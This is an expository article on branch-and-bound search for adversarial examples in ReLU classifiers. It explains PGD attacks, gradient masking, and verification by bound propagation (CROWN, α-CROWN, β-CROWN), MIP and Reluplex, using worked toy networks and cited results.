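# Branch-and-bound search for adversarial examples, and how proven-safe regions narrow it

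## Two ways to answer whether an attack exists

Branch-and-bound search for adversarial examples determines whether a small change to an input can fool a neural network. It divides the changes an attacker could make into regions, discards each region where it can prove that no change works, and searches the rest for an attack. It ends when it finds an attack or has discarded every region. Attackers and verifiers both use this method, and they start from the same definitions.

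A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one score for each class it knows. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Most of the work on branch and bound concerns ReLU networks, which compute their scores in layers. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write a layer as

z_i = ReLU(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

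Here z_0 is the input, W_i is a matrix of weights and b_i is a vector of constants. The last layer usually has no ReLU. Each ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged (it is "on") and replaces a negative one with zero (it is "off"). In any region of inputs where no ReLU switches between on and off, the scores are linear functions of the input, so the whole network is piecewise linear.

The attacker starts from an input x₀ that the network classifies correctly and may move it anywhere within a perturbation set C. The usual choice is the max-norm ball:

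C = {x : |x_j − x₀_j| ≤ ε for every coordinate j}.

Each pixel value may change by up to ε, independently of the others, so the "ball" is a box. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a common limit for small colour photographs is ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, so its box has 2^3072 corners, and the worst point may not be at one of them.

The margin f(x) is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. An adversarial example is a point x in C with f(x) < 0, which means the rival scores higher than the correct class. A ten-class problem has nine rivals and so nine margins. One can treat each rival as a separate problem or take the smallest of the nine margins, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) do in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

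To characterise a network's robustness at x₀, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) put it in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, someone has to establish one of two things:

- some x in C has f(x) < 0 (an attack);
- f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in C (a proof).

Either the box contains an attack or it doesn't, but the two answers need very different evidence. (At f(x) = 0 the two scores tie. Verifiers avoid deciding whether a tie counts as an attack by looking for a strictly positive bound.) An attack is a single input, which anybody can check by running the network on it. A proof that no attack exists has to cover every point of the box. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe the same asymmetry for defenders, where one working attack is enough to break a defence but the defender must show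 that no attack can succeed.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. At the current point it computes the gradient of the margin, which gives, for each pixel, whether raising that pixel would raise or lower the margin. It then moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that lowers it. If a pixel has now strayed more than ε from its original value, PGD puts it back at the limit. In one line:

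x_{t+1} = clip(x_t − α · sign(∇f(x_t))).

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the same procedure as climbing the training loss instead of descending the margin. An attacker repeats the step until progress stops, then starts again from other random points in the box. A serious attempt takes many steps; Zhang and colleagues used 500 restarts, with 1,000 steps per run.

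A toy network shows how this can fail. Let there be one input, with x₀ = 0 and ε = 1, so that x ranges from −1 to 1, and let the margin be

f(x) = 1 + 0.5x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5).

At x = 0 the margin is 1 and the slope is 0.5, so PGD moves left and stops at x = −1, where the margin is still 0.5. But an attack exists at the other end of the box, where f(1) = −0.5. With small steps, every start below 0.5 ends at −1 and only starts above 0.5 reach the attack, so a random restart succeeds one time in four. In a box with thousands of dimensions, the share of good starting points may be far smaller, and nobody knows it in advance.

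Mądry and colleagues took example images and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient methods will rarely find much higher losses than PGD does, but the researchers concede that their experiments do not exclude isolated points with a much higher loss.

PGD can also fail because the gradient is useless, a condition called gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. By repairing or replacing the gradients, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

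Gradient masking can occur even in networks trained without a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) trained ordinary classifiers to tell filled bubbles from empty ones on scanned ballots, then ran PGD on 500 filled bubbles. On two of the convolutional networks, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 500. The networks were so confident that their probability for the correct class was rounded to 1. The gradient of the usual training loss contains the difference between that probability and 1, so it became zero and PGD had no direction to move in. The attack worked again with a loss based on the difference between the raw scores.

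Results like these matter because researchers commonly report "robust accuracy" as the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under PGD. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that this figure is sensitive to how the attack is set up. To make the test more reliable, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a set of complementary attacks with no parameters to tune. Many networks that had seemed robust scored much worse under it. A stronger attack can only lower the figure, without showing how much further it could fall.

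### Why a failed proof proves nothing either

A verifier computes a lower bound on the margin, a number provably no greater than f(x) anywhere in the region. If the lower bound is positive, the region contains no adversarial example. If it is negative, the region may contain one, or the bound may be loose.

The toy network again shows why. Replace the weight 4 with 2.4, so that f(x) = 1 + 0.5x − 2.4·ReLU(x − 0.5). The smallest margin between −1 and 1 is now 0.3, at x = 1, and no attack exists. A crude way to bound the margin is to take the worst case of each term separately. The term 0.5x can fall to −0.5, and the ReLU term can fall to −1.2, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7. This bound is negative only because it combines two worst cases that no single input produces, since the first occurs only at x = −1 and the second only at x = 1.

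Practical verifiers bound the margin far more carefully than this, but their bounds are not always tight enough. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studied a broad family of methods that replace each ReLU with a looser, convex shape that is easier to compute with. The study used more than 22 CPU-years to find the best bound that any method in the family could give, but this bound did not significantly narrow the gap between what such verifiers could prove and what PGD could attack.

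A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proven actually holds. Verifiers that compute one bound and stop are sound but incomplete, since they sometimes return "unknown". A complete verifier, given enough time, always returns either a proof or an adversarial example. Completeness is possible for ReLU networks because N neurons have at most 2^N combinations of on and off. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is linear and its smallest margin is easy to compute exactly.

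In practice, a complete verifier can also time out instead of giving either answer. Finding the exact minimum of the margin is NP-hard, as Melis and colleagues note, and complete verifiers take exponential time in the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that even α,β-CROWN, the complete verifier that won the competition, can run out of time.

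### Hard instances

Zhang and colleagues call an input a hard instance when strong attacks find no adversarial example and verifiers cannot prove that none exists. Such inputs make up the gap between a network's attacked accuracy and its verified accuracy. Attacked accuracy counts every correctly classified input that no attack has broken, so it is an upper limit on the true robustness, while verified accuracy counts only the inputs with a proof and is a lower limit. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) also attributes the gap in its experiments to inputs that are neither certified nor broken by PGD.

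Attacks and verification together can leave many images undecided. One of the networks in Zhang and colleagues' study classified 6,314 of 10,000 test images correctly. Attacks found adversarial examples for 4,207 of those, and the verifier proved 900 safe, which left 1,207 undecided. The network's true robust accuracy was therefore between 9% and 21%.

Whether an instance is hard depends on the tools available at the time as much as on the input. The same study included two networks from earlier verification work that had been trained to be easy to verify, and newer verifiers left only one hard instance across both networks. A better verifier may prove a hard instance safe, or a better attack may find an adversarial example for it. Zhang and colleagues' method, BaB-Attack, tries to find such examples.

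### Branch and bound

When a bound is loose, we divide the region and bound each part again. This division is called a split, and each part is called a subproblem. The table shows the crude bound from above for both versions of the toy network.

| Region of x | Lower bound, weight 4 | Lower bound, weight 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| −1 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
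| 0.5 to 1 | −0.75 | 0.05 |

The whole interval is undecided for both networks. After a split at 0, the left half has a positive bound, so it is a proven-safe region and the search drops it permanently, a step known as pruning. The right half is still undecided, so the search splits it at 0.5. With weight 2.4, both quarters have positive bounds, so the network is robust on the whole interval. With weight 4, the bound on the last quarter is still negative. The ReLU is always on there, so the margin is exactly 3 − 3.5x, which is lowest at x = 1, the attack that PGD missed. The search used the same bounding method throughout and settled both cases by applying it to smaller regions.

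The ReLU switches on at 0.5, so the search could have made the same split by branching on whether the neuron is on or off. *Closing the Loop* (2026) says real verifiers can either divide the input set or fix the state of an unstable neuron, one whose input can be positive or negative within the region. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, describe the leading complete verifiers as this same loop built around an incomplete verifier, which examines each case. The search splits again wherever the result is inconclusive. Scale matters in practice, and α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor, according to Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*.

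### Any attack, or the nearest one

So far the question has been a yes-or-no one: does C contain any adversarial example? This is the decision problem. An attacker or an engineer may instead want the smallest change that works, which is an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖x − x₀‖ subject to f(x) ≤ 0.

Liu and colleagues treat the answer as the maximum disturbance that the network tolerates. That value determines whether an attack exists for any ε, since one exists exactly when ε exceeds it (leaving aside the case where the two are equal).

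The two problems need different pruning rules. In the decision problem, the search discards a region only if its lower bound is positive or the region turns out to be empty, and it stops at the first attack it finds. When looking for the nearest attack, the search continues after the first one and can also discard any region that contains nothing closer than the best attack so far. In the toy network with weight 4, the attack at x = 1 lies at distance 1. If the search then finds another at x = 0.9, it can discard everything from 0.9 to 1, even though every point there is an adversarial example, because none of them is closer. It still has to examine points nearer to x₀ until it reaches the true boundary at 6/7, about 0.857, and prove that no closer point is an attack.

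A second kind of optimisation looks for the lowest margin in C rather than the shortest distance. Li and colleagues describe separate modes in α,β-CROWN for verifying a property and for minimising a function. When minimising, the search can discard a region once its lower bound is above the lowest value found so far. For example, after finding a point with margin −0.5, it can discard a region whose lower bound is −0.4, even if that region contains attacks.

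A decision procedure alone can still narrow down the distance to the nearest attack if it is run at different radii. For the toy network, the answer is yes at ε = 1, no at 0.5, no at 0.75 and yes at 0.875. Each answer halves the remaining range, but each "no" requires a complete proof.

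## How a region is proved free of adversarial examples

The crude bound on the one-input toy network took the worst case of each term separately. Interval bound propagation does the same thing in every layer. The verifier starts from the limits on the pixels and works forward, storing a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. If lo and hi are the limits on the previous layer, a neuron with input z = Wx + b has the limits

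lowest z = W⁺·lo + W⁻·hi + b
highest z = W⁺·hi + W⁻·lo + b

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. The limits swap places for negative weights because a large input then gives a small product. The ReLU acts on both limits, and the next layer starts from the result.

These bounds are valid and take very little computation, but they don't account for neurons sharing inputs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls this the dependency problem. In a small network from *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025), interval bounds put the output between −56 and 32, while its real range is −33 to 18.89.

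The same problem occurs in the radio system studied in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026), where a neural network reconstructs images from radio symbols. An error in the receiver's phase estimate rotates all the symbols by the same angle, but intervals let each symbol rotate by a different angle. When the researchers specified the shared rotation for the verifier instead, the median bound on their large network's reconstruction error fell from 0.46 to 0.27.

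Linear bound propagation avoids much of this loss by keeping each bound as a function of the inputs until the last step. The best-known version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*.

### Two lines around each ReLU

Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the ReLU never switches and is linear already. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation, and CROWN places its output between two straight lines:

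αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope α from 0 to 1. The graph and the upper line enclose a triangle, the smallest convex shape containing the graph. At z = 0 the triangle's height is −ul/(u − l), so narrower limits on z give a smaller error.

In the one-input network with weight 2.4, x runs from −1 to 1 and the neuron's input is x − 0.5, so l = −1.5 and u = 0.5. The upper line works out as 0.25x + 0.25. Putting it in place of the ReLU gives

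f(x) ≥ 1 + 0.5x − 2.4(0.25x + 0.25) = 0.4 − 0.1x.

The right-hand side is lowest at x = 1, where it equals 0.3. This is the true minimum, so the verifier has proved the whole interval safe without splitting it. Unlike the crude bound, this one uses the same x in both terms.

### From the output back to the input

In a deeper network the verifier starts at the output and removes one layer at a time, a procedure called back-substitution:

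1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU with a line. If its weight is positive, use the lower line. If its weight is negative, use the upper line, since a larger output then means a smaller margin.
3. Replace each z with its formula in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

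The result is a linear function that is never above the margin in the region:

f(x) ≥ a·x + c.

Li and colleagues' α,β-CROWN tutorial compares back-substitution to the backward pass that computes gradients in training, and the two take about the same time. Back-substitution computes bounds that hold over the whole region, whereas a gradient describes the network at one point.

Minimising a linear function over a box needs no search. Each coordinate goes to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if it is negative. For a box of radius ε around x₀, the minimum is

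a·x₀ − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + … ) + c.

If the attacker's limit is on the Euclidean distance instead, the length of a replaces the sum of absolute values.

The verifier needs l and u for each hidden neuron before it can draw the lines. It computes them by running the same procedure with that neuron as the output, working layer by layer from the first. These intermediate bounds take most of the computation. For a network with m layers of n neurons, the total computation grows as m²n³. In the original CROWN experiments, Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

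### A safe network that the bound cannot prove safe

Linear bounds are exact for the one-input network, but two neurons are enough to make them fail. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

f = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

If both ReLUs are on, their outputs add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is on, its output is also at most 2. So the true minimum of the margin is 0.5, which it reaches everywhere on the edge x₁ = 1.

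Each neuron's input ranges from −2 to 2, so the upper line is 0.5z + 1 for both. Both ReLUs have a negative weight, so the verifier uses the upper line twice:

f ≥ 2.5 − [0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1] − [0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1] = 0.5 − x₁.

The minimum of 0.5 − x₁ over the box is −0.5, at x₁ = 1. The network is safe, but the verifier has to return "unknown".

The missing 1.0 comes from the gaps between the upper lines and the real ReLUs. At the point (1, 0), both neurons have input 1 and output 1, but the lines give 1.5, so each neuron adds an error of 0.5. At (1, 1), the first neuron has input 2, where the line is exact, and the second has input 0, where the line is too high by 1. The total error is the same all along the edge, but its split between the two neurons changes.

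### Tuning the lower slope

The slope α played no part in this example because both weights were negative. It matters when a ReLU has a positive weight. Consider a different margin on the same box, with z = x₁ + x₂:

g = 0.2 + ReLU(z) − 0.5z.

The function 0.2 + ReLU(z) − 0.5z equals 0.2 + 0.5|z|, so it is never below 0.2. Replacing ReLU(z) with αz, where α is between 0 and 1, gives the lower bound 0.2 + (α − 0.5)z. For z between −2 and 2, the minimum of this bound is −0.8 when α = 0 or α = 1. When α = 0.5, the terms in z cancel and the bound is exactly 0.2.

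The original CROWN used a fixed rule, setting α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU, but the smallest area does not always give the best bound on the margin, and here both values fail. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead adjusts every α by gradient ascent on the bound, a method now known as α-CROWN. Since any α between 0 and 1 is valid, the verifier can stop after a few steps and still have a sound bound.

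Tuning also helps indirectly, because the slopes in early layers affect the limits l and u in later layers, and tighter limits there mean smaller triangles. A linear program (LP), the standard alternative, cannot tighten the limits this way because it has to fix l and u in advance to remain linear. In an example that Xu and colleagues plotted, α-CROWN's bound started much looser than the LP's but became tighter after some optimisation.

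During branch and bound, however, using this advantage takes a lot of computation. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Clip-and-Verify* that hidden neurons usually outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude, so existing verifiers generally compute the intermediate bounds once and tune only the final bound in each subproblem. For one network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, full propagation took about 10 seconds per subproblem, while minimising the old linear functions over a smaller box took 0.3 seconds. Their method, clipping, therefore shrinks the box first.

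### Adding a split to the bound

Splitting a neuron removes its triangle relaxation, because the neuron is linear in both subproblems, z ≥ 0 and z < 0. But CROWN still minimises the final linear function over the whole input box, including points that violate the split.

If we require z ≥ 0, the ReLU is on and the margin is g = 0.2 + 0.5z. Over the whole box, this function is lowest at (−1, −1), where it gives a bound of −0.8. But z = −2 there, so that point belongs to the other subproblem.

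β-CROWN corrects for this with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard way of turning a constraint into a penalty. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, subtract βz from the bound, with β ≥ 0:

g ≥ 0.2 + 0.5z − βz whenever z ≥ 0.

Where the split z ≥ 0 holds, βz is zero or positive, so subtracting it never raises the bound and the inequality stays valid. Where the split fails, z is negative and subtracting βz raises the bound, so these points no longer lower the minimum. With β = 0.5 the bound becomes 0.2, which is exact. With β = 0.3 it is −0.2, which is looser but still valid. For the opposite subproblem, z < 0, the verifier adds βz instead.

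In a deep network, each split neuron has its own β, and the verifier adds the extra term when back-substitution reaches that neuron's layer. It then raises the bound by adjusting all the α and β values together:

minimum of f in the subproblem ≥ max over α and β of [min over the box of a(α, β)·x + c(α, β)].

As with α, the bound is sound even if the verifier doesn't find the best values. Wang and colleagues prove that if it does find them, and the intermediate bounds are fixed, the bound equals the optimum of the LP with the same splits.

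The β terms are also needed for completeness. Some splits contradict each other, which leaves a subproblem empty because no input satisfies them all. Bound propagation without β cannot detect this. Xu and colleagues give a case where the search remains undecided even after splitting every neuron, so their verifier called an LP solver when it could not decide. With β, the bound on an empty subproblem can rise without limit, and the verifier can recognise this.

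Replacing the LP with β-CROWN also made the search much faster. On a deep network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, a search that used LPs took 2,751 seconds per property on average and timed out on 39% of them. With β-CROWN and the same rule for choosing splits, it took 6 seconds and never timed out. Part of the gain comes from hardware, since β-CROWN runs many subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor and the LP solver does not.

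### What a negative bound means

A negative bound means only that the approximation contains a point below zero, so the network may or may not have an attack. For the one-input network with weight 4 above, the linear bound is −0.5x, which has a minimum of −0.5 at x = 1, and there is an attack at that point. The bound for the two-neuron network above is also −0.5, at x₁ = 1, but that network has no attack anywhere.

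Although the number cannot tell the two cases apart, running the network on the minimiser can. The verifier already knows the sign of each coefficient in a·x + c, so it gets this point almost for free:

x_k = lower limit if a_k ≥ 0, upper limit if a_k < 0.

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) tests this point as an attack candidate in every subproblem it cannot prove safe. In the one-input network with weight 4, the candidate is x = 1 and its real margin is −0.5, so the verifier immediately finds the attack that most PGD starts missed.

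In the two-neuron network, the candidate x₁ = 1 has a real margin of 0.5, so it is a spurious counterexample, a point that violates the property in the approximation but not in the network. Lowering the constant from 2.5 to 1.9 changes the bound to −0.1 − x₁, which has the same minimiser and a minimum of −1.1. The real margin at x₁ = 1 is now 1.9 − 2 = −0.1, so the same point is an adversarial example. With any constant between 2 and 3, the network is safe but this bound cannot prove it.

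A spurious candidate does not prove safety either, because there may be an attack elsewhere. Changing the constant in g from 0.2 to −0.1 makes the margin −0.1 + 0.5|z|, so the input (0, 0) becomes an attack. But with α = 0, the minimiser of the bound is the corner (1, 1), where the real margin is 0.9. The closed-form rule misses the attack because it always picks a corner of the box, and this network's attacks lie along a line through the middle.

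A spurious point is still useful, because the neurons with large gaps there are the ones that made the bound too low. Li, Song and Li use those gaps to choose the next split. They count only the gaps under upper lines, since α-CROWN can adjust the lower lines but an upper line stays fixed until l or u changes.

### Cheaper and tighter bounds

The table compares the main methods on the two-neuron network, whose true minimum is 0.5. In the cost column, n is the number of neurons per layer, κ the number of layers and q the number of terms in a zonotope.

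| Method | Lower bound | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.5 | a few passes through the network |
| Zonotopes | −0.5 | grows as n²κq |
| CROWN | −0.5 | grows as n³κ² |
| α-CROWN | −0.5 | repeated backward passes to tune α |
| LP with triangles | −0.5 | a solver run for each bound |
| Joint constraint on both neurons | 0.5 | finding a valid constraint |

A zonotope describes each neuron as a central value plus a sum of terms that vary between −1 and 1. Neurons that depend on the same input share its term, so dependencies carry through linear layers exactly. Each unstable ReLU adds a term of its own for the approximation error. In the two-neuron example, the zonotope for the margin is

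1.5 − x₁ − 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error terms. It ranges from −0.5 to 3.5. The lower end matches CROWN's, but the real maximum is 2.5, which even intervals get right. The standard zonotope is loose at the top because it encloses each ReLU between parallel lines, so the lower line has to take the slope of the upper one.

*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) gives the growth rates in the table. The number of terms q can grow with the total number of inputs and neurons, in which case zonotopes lose their apparent computational advantage over CROWN.

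A linear program (LP) finds the best bound that the triangles allow, given the limits on each neuron, but it is slow. Zhou and colleagues compared their graphics-processor method with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, on tightening bounds inside a search. With Gurobi limited to ten iterations, the two methods were about equally accurate, but a round took Gurobi 2.47 seconds and their method 0.0028 seconds. In the two-neuron example, an LP would not improve the bound, since its answer is also −0.5.

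To do better, a verifier has to consider the two neurons together. Their outputs satisfy

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 + x₁

everywhere in the box, whereas adding the two separate upper lines gives only 2 + x₁. With the joint constraint, f ≥ 1.5 − x₁, which is at least 0.5, so the region is proved safe without a split. This is a multi-neuron relaxation. It gets around the barrier that Salman and colleagues measured, which applies to methods that relax each neuron separately.

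Finding joint constraints for every neuron in a large network takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them only for a small set of neurons, chosen with rules designed for picking splits. Adding this method to Marabou, an established verifier, let it solve 49% more problems with 17% less running time. The tests used fully connected networks for handwritten digits, so the gain may not carry over to larger image models.

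Semidefinite programming also gives tight bounds, but it is usually slower still. It is particularly useful when the attacker's limit is a Euclidean distance, because the allowed inputs then form a ball, and ordinary bound propagation relaxes each ReLU over a box that contains the ball. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) shows that, for a ball centred on zero, this can loosen the relaxation of a ReLU layer by a factor of up to √n, where n is the number of dimensions.

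A looser bound can prove more images safe in less time than a tighter one if it is applied to many small regions. Wang and colleagues compared several verifiers on a digit classifier whose robust accuracy was at most 76.5%, as measured by PGD attacks. CROWN alone proved 1.0% of the images safe, in 0.1 seconds per image. A semidefinite method proved 43.4% but took more than 20 hours per image, and PRIMA, a multi-neuron method, proved 44.5% in 136 seconds. β-CROWN proved 70.5% in 21 seconds by using branch and bound to split the problem into small regions and computing a fast bound on each. The comparison dates from 2021 and the methods ran on different hardware, but the gap is large. It was much smaller on some of the other networks, and on one residual network PRIMA and β-CROWN both proved 24.8%, which was also the upper limit.

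The network's design also affects how tight the bounds are. Fingerhut and colleagues build networks as the difference of two parts whose outputs never fall when an input rises. Evaluating both parts at two opposite corners of the box is enough to bound the output, and training can tighten that bound. On deep networks, the bounds were narrower than those from zonotopes or CROWN and only 5.1% wider than those from α-CROWN, with a tiny fraction of the computation. These were small regression and control models, and an attacker or verifier given an existing classifier cannot rebuild it this way.

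Training can help with a conventional architecture too. Le and colleagues trained their large radio decoder to react less sharply to changes in its input. The certified limit on its average pixel error fell to 0.08 from above 1, which was useless because pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

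## How the search splits regions and discards the safe ones

The linear bound on the two-neuron network f = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is −0.5, although the network is safe. Branch and bound can settle such a case, and the whole loop fits in a few lines:

```
open = {the whole perturbation set C}
while open is not empty:
    take a subproblem S out of open
    compute a lower bound on the margin in S
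    if the bound is positive, or S is empty:
        drop S                                   (pruning)
    else if S has no unstable neuron left:
        find the exact minimum with a linear program
        if it is negative: return its minimiser  (attack)
        otherwise: drop S
    else:
        run the network on the bound's minimiser x*
        if f(x*) < 0: return x*                  (attack)
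        split S in two and put both parts in open
return "no attack exists"
```

The search can process open subproblems in any order, which affects how soon it finds an attack but not the verdict. When the splits are on ReLUs, x* may lie outside S, because bound propagation minimises over the whole input box. A negative margin at x* is still an attack, because x* is still in C.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general version that searches for the lowest margin. The search records the lowest margin found so far and drops any subproblem whose lower bound is higher. Starting the record at 0 turns this into a search for an attack. If time runs out, the lowest bound among the open subproblems is still a lower bound on the margin everywhere in C.

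On the two-neuron network, the search looks at five subproblems:

| Subproblem | Linear bound on f | Minimum | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | 0.5 − x₁ | −0.5 | split on x₁ + x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 1.5 − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) | 0.5 | prune |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.5 | split on x₁ − x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | prune |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 | prune |

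After the first split, the first ReLU is off where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and the bound there rises to the true minimum. Where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, however, the bound's minimiser is (1, 1), a spurious counterexample. Its error comes entirely from the second neuron, so the search has to split that neuron too. That split leaves no region open, which proves the network safe.

### Why the verdict is correct

At every stage, each point of C lies either in an open subproblem or in one that the search has dropped. Splitting preserves this because every input satisfies z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0. The search drops only regions that are empty or free of attacks, so once no subproblems are open, C contains no attacks. The search reports an attack only after running the real network on it. In exact arithmetic, a loose bound can therefore slow the search but cannot produce a wrong answer.

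With ReLU splits, the search is also complete, because after at most N splits on any path every neuron is fixed.

Input splits come with a weaker guarantee. The bounds get tighter as the boxes shrink, so the search ends if the lowest margin is clearly above or below zero. If it is exactly zero, the search may never end. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give a tiny example, a network that computes

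max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x), with x and y between 0 and 1.

The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. If the search keeps halving the range of x, the upper bound on the output in the part next to x = 1 is 1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 1) after n halvings, which is always above 1. Halving y as well doesn't help, because every box with its top corner at (1, 1) contains points on both sides of the line y = x, so the neuron stays unstable. One ReLU split is enough, because the output is y when y − x ≥ 0 and x otherwise.

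### From Reluplex to a common framework

Several verifiers follow this loop, though their designers described them in quite different terms. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It gives every ReLU one variable for its input z and one for its output y, and temporarily allows y to differ from max(0, z). It repairs the linear constraints first, then picks a ReLU where y and max(0, z) still differ and repairs that, which may break a linear constraint again. Since the repairs could go on forever, Reluplex splits any ReLU it has repaired too often.

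The test case was ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Work on the method continues with *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for convolutional networks, which notes that the splits guarantee termination but are often unnecessary.

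Planet, which Rüdiger Ehlers also published in 2017, sets the ReLUs to on or off one at a time and checks after each choice whether an attack is still possible. The check uses the triangle around each unstable ReLU. Reluplex uses a looser shape, with y ≤ u in place of the triangle's slanted upper line. On the two-neuron network, Reluplex's starting bound is −1.5 and Planet's is −0.5.

Mixed-integer programming (MIP) reaches the same search from another direction. It describes the network exactly, with one yes-or-no variable a for each unstable ReLU:

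y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

The constraints force y = 0 and z ≤ 0 when a = 0, and y = z and z ≥ 0 when a = 1. A general-purpose MIP solver can then minimise the margin by its own branch and bound, which starts by letting a take any value from 0 to 1. For a fixed z, the upper limit u·a on y rises with a, while the other upper limit, z − l(1 − a), falls. The two meet at a = (z − l)/(u − l), so the highest y allowed is u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper side of the triangle. The solver therefore begins with Planet's relaxation, and setting a to 0 or 1 is a ReLU split.

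The solver's speed depends heavily on l and u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, therefore built a verifier, MIPVerify, that computes quick interval limits first and runs linear programs only for neurons that still look unstable. Stable neurons need no yes-or-no variable. On a digit classifier trained for robustness, MIPVerify averaged 3.5 seconds and 1.9 subproblems per image. When the researchers computed the limits over all valid images instead of the small box around each one, the averages rose to 58 seconds and 650 subproblems. The better encoding let them handle networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. For one digit classifier, they found an attack on 4.38% of the test images and proved the rest safe.

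Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet are both special cases of branch and bound, which made it possible to compare their parts and recombine them into new methods, including BaBSB and BaBSR.

| Verifier | Bound for each subproblem | What it splits |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | linear constraints with y ≤ u | the ReLU it has repaired too often |
| Planet | triangles | ReLUs, without ranking them |
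| MIPVerify | MIP relaxation with tight l and u | ReLUs, by the solver's own rules |
| BaBSB | triangles, with l and u recomputed by linear programs | the input with the best estimated gain |
| BaBSR | triangles, with quick limits | the ReLU with the best estimated gain |

On 188 ACAS Xu properties, Reluplex solved 79% within two hours, while BaBSB solved 98% within one hour. Reluplex and Planet used a slower linear-programming solver, which accounts for some of the difference. BaBSB takes much longer on each subproblem (1.81 seconds, against 0.30 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet) but has far fewer to solve.

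### Splitting an input or a neuron

Halving the range of one input can tighten the limits on every neuron and never creates an empty subproblem, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular neuron becomes stable. A ReLU split removes one triangle, but it leaves the limits in earlier layers unchanged unless the verifier does extra work. On the two-neuron network, repeatedly halving the longest side of the box takes nine subproblems instead of five.

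Splitting on inputs works well for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. A small colour photograph has 3,072 inputs, so halving every range once would create 2^3072 boxes, while halving only one range barely changes the bound. BaBSB also has to estimate the gain for every input before each split, which is slow when there are thousands.

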